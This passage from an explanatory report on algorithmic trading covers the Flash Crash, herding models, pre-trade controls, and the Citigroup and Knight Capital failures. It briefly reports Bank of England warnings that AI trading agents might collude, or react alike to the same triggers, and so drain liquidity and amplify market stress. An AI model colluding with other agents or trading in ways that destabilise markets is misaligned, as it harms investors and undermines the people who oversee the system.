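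The data also leave out every order that never traded, so they can't show who cancelled their offers to buy as the book shrank to under 1% of its morning level. Those cancellations would be the most direct evidence for the claim that market makers withdrew together.

### The dispute over causes

On the day the official report came out, CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million and less than 9% of volume while the program was running, and that the sales were legitimate hedging. The last point is correct but does not bear on what caused the crash. The percentages are less persuasive than they look, because volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands, so hot-potato trading makes any large seller look small. The order was more than twelve times the most that Kirilenko and colleagues' two groups ever held together, which was under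 6,000 contracts.

CME's argument does point to the conditions in which the order arrived. According to the official report, the same fund group had sold as many contracts once before, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about twenty minutes. This suggests that the program's design mattered more than the order's size, although the market was also much more nervous in May.

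Others disagreed about facts as well as emphasis. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately, which would make it a patient seller. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's own trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and the matching exchange-traded fund may have broken down during the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that the pattern of buying and selling showed signs of trouble hours before 2:32. Five years after the crash, prosecutors named Sarao's spoofing as another contributing cause.

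In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Most of these explanations are compatible. Nervous investors and a thin order book made the market fragile, the program supplied more selling than the market could take, and fast traders and arbitrageurs passed the selling on. A regulator that wanted to prevent a repeat could address any of these without deciding which was most to blame.

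### Recent disruptions

There is less evidence about newer episodes. When cryptocurrencies crashed on 10 October 2025, SUI lost about 22% of its price and Ethereum Classic about 28% in a single hour, according to data in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not offer a cause, and hourly prices could not establish one. Researchers who studied the 2010 episode could test explanations because they knew which account was on each side of every trade.

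Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of India's National Stock Exchange, blamed algorithms for turmoil in the closing auction and said traders should retrain their programs instead of asking the regulator to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). He may be right, but an exchange has an interest in defending its auction, and his remarks are weaker evidence than a regulator's investigation would be. A program tuned to one set of auction rules can go wrong under another even if neither the program nor the rules are faulty.

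### Better on most days, less reliable on the worst

Most of the evidence in favour of automated trading comes from ordinary trading days. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began to update its best prices automatically. This helped trading programs, which could react to the new prices faster than people could. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, so the study could compare shares that had the new system with shares still waiting for it. More algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads of large companies' shares, but the effect on small companies' shares was unclear.

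That is good evidence about cause, because the exchange's timetable had little to do with events at any one company. Narrower spreads save investors money on every trade, and those savings should be weighed against any estimate of the harm from crashes. But the study measured typical trading conditions, and a market that has had narrow spreads for years can still suddenly run out of buyers.

*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard and colleagues, 2018) examined what high-frequency traders did during the largest ten-second price moves in Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009. These traders on balance supplied liquidity when one share moved sharply, buying while others sold, but they took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares moved sharply at once. The researchers found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the extreme moves.

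This fits the idea of limited room. A market maker can afford a loss on one share if its other positions are safe, but a fall in many shares at once uses up its capital everywhere. It also means that fast traders are most dependable when a single share falls, which matters least for the market as a whole. Both studies are old, and the firms and programs they describe have changed a great deal since. The studies are a better guide to market makers' incentives than to how much liquidity today's firms would supply in a crash.

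### Can a regulator see the danger in advance?

Some programs may steady a market while others unsettle it, and a regulator would like to know which kind dominates before anything goes wrong. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) proves that in a simple model a regulator cannot determine this from the usual measures. The model concerns automated market makers, which handle much cryptocurrency trading. They are formulas that set prices from the contents of a pool of two assets. If a pool holds 1,000 coins and $10,000, the price is $10 per coin. The formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so someone who adds $100 takes out 9.9 coins and moves the price to about $10.20.

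In each period the price changes as follows:

price change = *β* × (direction of the last change) + news

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. Moves tend to continue if most traders follow the herd, which makes *β* positive, and to reverse if most trade against the last move, which makes *β* negative. Rises and falls are equally common in both markets, so in each, half of all price changes centre on +*β* and half on −*β*. The two markets have the same volatility, the same share of bad periods and, if the same number of people trade, the same turnover.

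The two markets differ in the order of events. When *β* is as large as the typical piece of news, a fall in price follows another fall 84% of the time in the herding market and 16% of the time in the other. Runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and 1.2 in the other. A regulator could detect this by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. By Aldridge's formula, 27 observations are enough for 95% confidence when *β* is that large. If *β* is only a tenth as large, the test may need about 2,700.

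The proof is sound and useful as a warning, since rules based on volatility or volume are popular. Its assumptions limit how far it applies:

- news in one period is independent of news in the next, has a typical size that never changes, and is as likely to be good as bad;
- traders react only to the direction of the last move, and always by the same amount;
- the balance between the two kinds of trader stays fixed while the regulator collects data.

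The last of these is the most doubtful in a crash. At one observation a second, 2,700 observations take 45 minutes, which is longer than the 36 minutes the Flash Crash lasted from first sale to recovery. The test could identify a market that is always prone to herding, but it would be too slow to detect one that becomes fragile in an afternoon.

Real data also differ from the model. In almost two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies, Aldridge and colleagues found that bad hours clustered slightly more than chance would produce, but the direction of one hour's move barely helped predict the next. The clustering came from volatility, which tends to stay high once it has risen. The model's assumption about news rules out this persistence. A regulator using the proposed test on these markets would have found no herding to worry about, even though bad hours were clustering.

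A second part of the theory lets traders follow the herd, trade against it or stay out. In the model, trading against the herd always loses money, and following it becomes more profitable as more people do so, so either everyone joins or nobody does. Market makers who earn the spread restore stability, but they all leave together once enough money is following the herd, and they return only after that amount has fallen well below the level at which they left. This result depends on the herd continuing to trade however much it loses. Real trend-followers run out of money or change their minds, which should weaken the effect over time.

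Aldridge and colleagues' *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* was a pilot for the same line of research. They used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of program on those cryptocurrency prices. One was rewarded for risk-adjusted profit, one received a bonus for trading often (a rough stand-in for a manipulator), and one received a bonus for following recent trends. The trend-follower had the most frequent but shortest bad spells, while the manipulator had the rarest and longest. They therefore suggest regulating particular kinds of behaviour instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or turnover.

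The pilot only weakly supports that advice. The researchers trained each program separately, and its trades did not move prices, so the bad spells were the program's losses, not the market's. They say they judged the findings by eye from one training run per set-up, but elsewhere in the paper they mention averages over five runs. The trend-follower's result is also partly built into its strategy. Aldridge's theoretical paper shows that a program that follows the last period's move and sells half its maximum holding after each fall cannot suffer more than two bad periods in a row, even as its selling prolongs the market's bad spell. A supervisor who looked only at each firm's losses could therefore conclude that herding was harmless.

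### What central banks and international bodies say about AI

The Bank of England, which has said the most about AI trading and financial stability, has so far treated it mainly as a future risk. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, though he mentioned herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 1 April 2026 the Financial Policy Committee said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, but that this could change quickly (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

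The Bank of England's warnings have since become more urgent. In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything they do (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), explains that the matter was urgent because AI capabilities had surprised the Bank that spring and it expected more surprises. By November, Hall was warning that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

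In its November assessment, the Bank still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. An October survey of British financial firms, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), found that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial business, so they overstate how many firms let an agent trade. The committee also said that harm could arise even if every system did what its owner intended. The Flash Crash had already shown this with much simpler programs.

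No one can yet trace a crash to AI agents, so the Bank of England is turning to simulation. Its Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, has AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market to see how they behave together. In October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effects on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Either exercise could show whether agents built on similar models sell at the same time, but not how often real firms would deploy such agents or what limits they would set.

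International bodies share the concern about similar behaviour. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient but also faster and harder to monitor in times of stress. Gong lists correlated models and dependence on a few suppliers among the worries of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national regulators. The FSB's twelve practices for responsible AI adoption cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, which a firm can mostly handle by itself. A firm could follow them carefully and still not know that thirty competitors were running a similar model, because it would need information from all of them to find out.

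## Checks on orders before they reach the market

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can stop an order before it reaches the venue. These checks suit harms that manipulation law handles badly, because a broker can reject a far too large order without knowing whether fraud, a typing error or a faulty program produced it. American law places the main duty to run these checks on the broker with market access, while European law places it on the firm that runs the algorithm and on any firm that lets clients trade under its trading ID.

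### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. It applies to every broker or dealer that can send securities orders to an exchange or an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers with sellers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, also requires these brokers to check the orders of customers with direct or sponsored access. A hedge fund that is not a broker has no duties under the rule, but every order it sends to an exchange must pass a broker's checks.

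The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires two sets of checks. The financial checks limit how much the broker could lose. They must reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital limit;
- orders with an inappropriate price or size, either singly or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The regulatory checks must block orders that break rules that apply before an order is entered, such as a trading halt, and orders in securities the customer may not trade. They must also keep unauthorised people off the system and give the broker's surveillance staff immediate reports of trades. All of these controls need only be "reasonably designed", so an error that gets through does not in itself put the broker in breach. The standard resembles negligence, except that a regulator can act before anyone has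 lost money.

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". If a fund with a $5 million limit wants to place a $6 million order, only the broker can raise the limit, and it must record why. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows a broker to use checking software from an exchange or another supplier, provided the supplier is independent of the customer and the broker alone controls the settings. The broker can't rely solely on the supplier's assurance that the software works.

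The one exception is that a broker may assign particular regulatory checks, but never the financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better. The first broker remains responsible for the checks it assigns.

The SEC staff also rejected a shortcut called "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and immediately tries to cancel it. The order could trade before the cancellation arrives.

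Each year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This requirement makes it harder for senior managers to deny responsibility for the controls. It does less to ensure that limits are set well, since a chief executive can honestly certify a system whose limits later prove far too high.

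The rule does not cover ordinary futures. The program that sold 75,000 E-minis during the Flash Crash would therefore have been outside it.

### The five European controls

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific about the checks. Article 15 requires five controls, illustrated here with invented limits for a $10 share:

| Control | What it does | Example |
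|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from a reference price | No order more than 5% from the last price |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much money | $50,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares | 5,000 shares |
| Message limit | Stops a program from sending too many orders, changes and cancellations | 50 a second |
| Repeated-execution throttle | Switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions | 1,000 executions |

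After a throttle switches off a strategy, only a designated staff member may turn the strategy back on. Article 15 also requires limits on market and credit risk, which serve much the same purpose as the American credit and capital limits.

ESMA expects a firm to apply all five controls to every instrument it trades algorithmically, and to explain any omission in its annual self-assessment. A firm cannot rely solely on the venue's checks. Both the EU and the United States treat market makers' quotes as orders, which matters because a quoting program can send thousands of quotes in a few minutes.

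### A loop that passes every check on single orders

Suppose a fund gives its broker a parent order to buy 100,000 shares at about $10. The broker's program splits this into child orders of 200 shares, sends ten a second, and should stop after 500 orders. But a fault prevents the program from recording its purchases, so it treats the parent order as unfilled and keeps buying.

Each child order is for 200 shares, costs about $2,000 and is close to the market price, so nothing looks wrong with it. The table shows when each check would stop the loop, assuming every order fills at about $10.

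| Check | When it stops the loop | Shares bought by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Price, size and value of each order | Never | No limit |
| 50 messages a second | Never | No limit |
| Throttle at 1,000 executions | After 100 seconds | 100,000 |
| Customer credit limit of $5 million | After 250 seconds | 400,000 |
| Cumulative check against the parent order | After 50 seconds | None |

The cumulative check adds the shares the program has bought to those in its open buy orders, and rejects any child order that would take the total above 100,000. It must keep its own count, because a total supplied by the faulty program would be wrong too. It should also leave out cancelled orders, since a program that is working correctly may cancel and replace the same 200-share order many times.

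ESMA expects firms to check both parent and child orders, and to apply a cumulative check when an automated strategy sends the child orders. The Market Access Rule has no explicit parent-order test, but it refers to duplicate orders and to orders "over a short period of time", which suggests a similar cumulative check.

In May 2021, a client's order in a single share sent a system at Citigroup's London trading firm into a loop that generated about 600 child orders a second. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, describes the incident. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped the loop at 14:45. At that rate a million orders take about half an hour, so the loop had probably been running for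 more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

Four months earlier, Citigroup had decided to switch off some checks on parent orders because another of its systems already performed them. A software bug caused the change to also disable checks for duplicate child orders, volume and price. The disabled checks produced no alerts, so the staff monitoring the algorithm had no warning, and a firm that watches only for alerts cannot tell whether a check has found nothing wrong or stopped running.

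### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 sets out in detail who may override a check. The flash crash in Nordic shares in May 2022, which coincided with another Citigroup error, led to the briefing. In 2024 ESMA and the national authorities jointly reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had built the checks into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

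The briefing is not binding, and firms need not explain why they depart from it. But it interprets binding articles of RTS 6, so a supervisor may allege that a firm that ignores it has breached the regulation. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* suggests that British firms may also find the briefing useful, because they must comply with similar rules.

| | Hard block | Soft block |
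|---|---|---|
| Effect | Stops the order | Warns the trader, at a lower threshold |
| Status | Mandatory | Strongly recommended |
| Who sets the limit | Trading, risk and compliance staff together | Ideally the same people, but the trading desk may do it after training |
| Can the trader override it? | No | Yes |

ESMA does not regard a block as hard if the trading desk can dismiss it. A trader may not bypass a hard block by splitting the rejected order into smaller ones, or override it with a colleague's consent. A firm that still wants to send a blocked order can either review the limit, with risk and compliance staff taking part, or use an exceptional procedure for that one trade, which requires the risk function to verify the order and a designated person to authorise it.

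Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size of the automated quotes they gave clients about 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required. Of these changes, 31 were increases. According to the PRA, the traders did not know they needed approval.

Soft blocks are useful because an unusual order is often correct, and a trader can confirm this in seconds. But people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. In November 2020 a Citigroup trader dismissed a price-limit warning that turned out to matter, and explained that traders saw the same pop-up frequently because of data problems. ESMA recommends making traders take an active step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. This would probably catch more mistakes than an "OK" button, at least while such warnings remained rare.

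### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the incident.

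The trader checked the total in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up showed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks. Only the first 18 warnings were visible without scrolling. The basket had also triggered a soft block for totals above $100 million, but because of the missing data the message said only that the system could not find the total. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

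| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which limited the damage. Even so, it sold about $100 million of shares a minute across 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's trading, but the timing and scale of the selling make a causal link very likely.

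Within about six seconds, 284 alerts appeared on a Citigroup monitoring screen, one for each oversized order that had reached the algorithm. This was only slightly slower than the five seconds RTS 6 allows, so speed was not the main problem. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the alerts. While prices fell, that desk called other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. A second monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, more than twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

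The trader found the mistake at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares, and cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30. The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

Citigroup's controls had stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, yet the firm still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the firm had never introduced it in London. A hard block comparing each order with the share's average daily volume would also have stopped the whole basket. London had such a block for orders that went straight to exchanges, but not for orders that went through the trading algorithm.

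The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA treated the breaches as negligent or inadvertent. It calculated its fine starting from 15% of the revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced a control that London lacked. The fine therefore depended more on how long London had gone without the control than on the damage caused that morning.

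The PRA put more weight on earlier warnings. It had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018, and in August 2020 the firm's own auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders were overriding soft blocks appropriately. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes the case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

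### Who answers for someone else's program

A firm that gives clients access to the market through its own connection remains responsible for how they use it. In the EU, a provider of direct electronic access must run its own checks on every client order, separate from any the client runs, and only the provider may change the limits those checks apply. The European Commission adds in the regulation's recitals that a provider should know enough about a client's intentions, capabilities, finances and trustworthiness. That is harder if the client uses a learning program and cannot say in advance how the program will trade.

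Firms are also responsible for software they buy. Where a firm cannot control a supplier's system directly, ESMA lets it meet some technical requirements through a contract in which the supplier promises to comply. The firm must still help set the limits and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If it outsources risk management, someone inside the firm must still help set the checks from a risk perspective. A firm therefore cannot substitute a supplier's default settings for its own judgement about risk.

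Retail customers who connect AI agents to their brokerage accounts are a harder case, but it is fairly clear that in the United States a broker with market access must check an agent's orders as it would anyone else's. The SEC staff have said in guidance that the checks apply to all orders, whether a person enters them or a computer generates them from pre-programmed instructions. An AI agent may not follow pre-programmed instructions in quite that sense, but the rule makes no exception based on how an order originated.

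Those checks mainly protect the broker and the market. Suppose a customer tells an agent to sell 50 shares at $10 and it sells 500. A $5,000 order at the market price would pass every check, because the rule doesn't require the broker to compare an order with what the customer wanted. Who bears the loss would depend on the customer's agreement with the broker and on other law.

The duty may also fall on a firm the customer has never heard of. If a trading app reaches exchanges only through a larger broker, the rule applies to the larger broker, which may set one credit limit for the whole app. A limit of $500 million would not stop one customer's agent from repeatedly buying and selling the same few shares. If the app sends the order to a trading firm that fills it away from exchanges, as happens with many small investors' orders, the order need not count towards the rule's credit limit.

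In the EU, ESMA counts a firm as trading algorithmically if it executes another market participant's algorithmic order. If "market participant" includes retail customers, a small, otherwise manual broker could fall under RTS 6 because a customer chose to use an agent. ESMA may not have intended this, but brokers that allow agents to connect would be sensible to plan for it.

### How often regulators enforce the rule

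The SEC, FINRA and individual exchanges all bring cases under the Market Access Rule, so the cases are hard to count. The SEC's best-known penalties range from $4 million to $12.5 million. Besides Knight Capital and Morgan Stanley, the SEC fined Goldman Sachs $7 million in 2015 over its mistaken option trades, and Merrill Lynch $12.5 million in 2016 over controls that failed to prevent several sudden price moves.

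Exchanges' penalties can be far smaller. In a recent settlement, Nasdaq Texas censured TD Securities and fined it $85,000. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that the firm's price check allowed a 5% deviation for shares above $50. The exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3%. An order to buy a $60 share at $62.40, which is 4% too high, would have passed the firm's check. The firm's predecessor had also failed to apply the check to orders that clients changed electronically, so a client could have replaced a sensible price with a wrong one.

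A fine of $85,000 is small for a large broker and probably matters less than the censure and the cost of correcting the controls. But the exchange acted against weak controls without having to show that they caused a crash.

These cases are weak evidence of how well the checks work overall, because errors that a check stops rarely become public, while those that get through can end in a published settlement.

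### Who sets the limits, and what they miss

Regulators in both systems let firms choose their own limits. The SEC staff call this a matter of "reasonable business judgment", although a broker must be able to justify its choice. This freedom makes sense because an order for 50,000 shares may be routine in one company's stock and equal several days' trading in another's. But a tight limit loses a firm business every time it blocks a genuine order, while a loose one does the firm no harm until something goes wrong, and other investors may then bear part of the loss. Firms therefore have some incentive to set limits too high.

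Merrill Lynch set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that typically traded about 79,000 shares a day. Citigroup's hard block on orders in a single stock was $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order in the basket its trader meant to enter. The average order in the basket the trader entered by mistake was about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed.

Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million and gave its London desk a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets, matching New York's. The block would have stopped the $444 billion order, but $4 billion is still 69 times what the trader intended and nearly three times what Citigroup sold that morning. A mistyped $3.9 billion basket might well get past the block, and the firm would then have to rely on its other controls.

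Limits also go out of date. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a certain percentage since the order arrived. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 incident. ESMA now expects firms to recalibrate their limits periodically and to record how often each check triggers. A check that never triggers may be too loose, or it may have had no bad orders to stop. Tightening a limit can also add risk, because a narrow price collar can block genuine buyers during a sharp fall, when sellers need them.

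Blocking an order can do damage if the order was half of a pair. In May 2018 Citigroup tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price for a client. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff at first noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2 million shares of it back to the exchange without the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

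Pre-trade checks are also poor at detecting manipulation. The spoof orders in the earlier example, for 1,000 or 2,000 shares close to the market price, would fall within all the limits used in this section. American and European rules therefore rely mainly on surveillance after orders have reached the market.

Most importantly, each firm's checks cover only its own orders. A fund with a $5 million limit at each of five brokers can trade $25 million without any broker seeing the total. If the thirty firms that rent the same model each sold $50 million of shares within their limits, they would sell $1.5 billion in total, slightly more than Citigroup sold by mistake, and no firm would have a reason to block any order.

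## Testing trading programs before and after deployment

Testing is supposed to find faults in a trading program before it trades, while pre-trade controls limit the damage a faulty program can do. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to test a trading program before releasing it and after any substantial update. The firm's methods must ensure that the program behaves as intended, follows the venue's rules, keeps working in a stressed market and does not add to disorder there. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release.

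### Four kinds of test

Conformance testing checks that a program works with a venue's systems. Suppose a program cancels an offer to sell 200 shares, and the exchange confirms the cancellation in a message format it introduced last month. If the program misreads the message, it will keep counting the offer as open. A conformance test should find this error, because it covers how the program processes the venue's data and how its orders interact with the matching engine. A firm must repeat the test when the venue's systems change materially, even if its own program hasn't changed. But the test covers only the mechanics of trading. Coscia's programs could well have passed, because their decoy orders reached the exchange and were cancelled as planned.

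Simulation runs the program in an artificial market, which may replay a past one or follow an invented scenario. It can show how a strategy behaves, such as whether the program keeps selling as prices collapse. A replay contains only past events, so the firm with the stuck data feed could have replayed all five years of its data without finding the fault. An invented scenario could include a stuck feed, but only if someone thought to include it. RTS 6 requires firms to do this testing away from their live systems. They may use an environment supplied by a venue, a software vendor or a provider of direct electronic access, but they remain fully responsible for the testing.

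Capacity testing, which RTS 6 calls stress testing, checks whether systems can cope with heavy traffic, but not whether they send the right orders. Once a year, a firm must run tests with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it reached in the previous six months. The rule sets no interval for measuring the peak, so a firm whose busiest day had 40 million messages could spread 80 million evenly over eight and a half hours, about 2,600 a second, without testing how its systems would handle a burst of 20,000 in one second.

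A live pilot exposes the program to real traders, with orders too small to do much harm. It can reveal faults in the connections between live systems and show how other traders respond to the program's small orders. It doesn't show how larger orders would move prices. In the order book from the first section, buying 200 shares costs $10.01 each, while buying 1,300 costs about $10.025 each and leaves nobody selling. Short pilots also tend to miss rare conditions. If a program fails in market conditions that occur on one trading day in 250, a 20-day pilot has a 92% chance of missing them. RTS 6 doesn't require a pilot as such, but before release a firm must set limits on the program's orders and positions and on how many instruments and venues it trades.

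### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through an installation error. Most of these tests would have missed that error.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest whether Power Peg would still stop.

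In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading scheme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code for the scheme, intended to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth server, which kept the old code, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

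The scheme opened on 1 August:

1. From 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.
2. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping.
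3. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.
4. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for unmatched trades, but could not quickly tell where they came from.
5. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

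In about 45 minutes, Knight's 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

| Error | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
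| Moving the counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg | A retest, which could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped |
| Missing the eighth server | A second technician's check, or a test order sent through each server |
| Ignoring 97 emails | Making the messages part of routine system monitoring |
| Sending child orders for completed parent orders | Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
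| Building up billions of dollars in positions | An automatic block linked to a capital limit |
| Removing the good code from seven servers | A written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system |

The new code worked, so testing it more thoroughly would not have helped. The mistake was on a live server, and a separate test environment cannot show which files a live server contains.

A live pilot could have found the mistake, but Knight's staged installation was not one because the exchange's scheme had not yet opened. If the router assigned orders to its eight servers at random, eight test orders would have missed the faulty server about a third of the time, and Knight would have needed 35 orders to bring that chance below 1%. Sending one small order through each server would have been quicker and more reliable.

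Knight's account for unmatched trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm built up its unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a block at that limit would have triggered almost immediately. The screen staff used to monitor risk did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. A European-style capacity test might have revealed the delay, because such tests must cover a firm's controls as well as its trading systems.

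Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software development. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### Yearly reviews and American guidance

Knight had reviewed its controls before the failure, as the Market Access Rule required, but its first review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also missed a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems might send mistaken orders.

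Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation, RTS 6, requires a firm to assess its programs, governance, continuity plans and overall compliance every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. ESMA expects the assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article and give reasons for the firm's view of its compliance. This format makes omissions easier to spot, but a firm could follow it and still repeat Knight's mistake. A list of rules encourages people to describe the controls they have, when they also need to imagine how a program might fail.

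American rules for brokers are less specific about testing. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, issued in March 2015, is guidance and mostly lists practices firms "should consider". These include having people other than the developers test new code, validating it more than once, keeping old versions, and starting with a small pilot where feasible. A firm does not automatically break a rule by ignoring a suggestion, though it may fall short of its duties even if it follows them all.

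American and European testing requirements differ less than they seem to. FINRA's general supervision rule is binding, and according to its notice, firms must have appropriate procedures for testing their algorithms. The SEC also penalised Knight for lacking procedures for installing code, although the Market Access Rule doesn't mention installation. Still, an American regulator has to argue that a reasonable firm would have run the missing test, while a European one can often cite the article that requires it.

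Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity"), which the SEC adopted in 2014, is more demanding, but it mainly covers exchanges, clearing agencies and larger alternative trading systems. Its text in the eCFR, *Obligations related to policies and procedures of SCI entities*, requires these bodies to have procedures for testing every system change before it takes effect and for testing capacity periodically. They must also plan to resume trading by the next business day after a widespread disruption and to restore critical systems within two hours.

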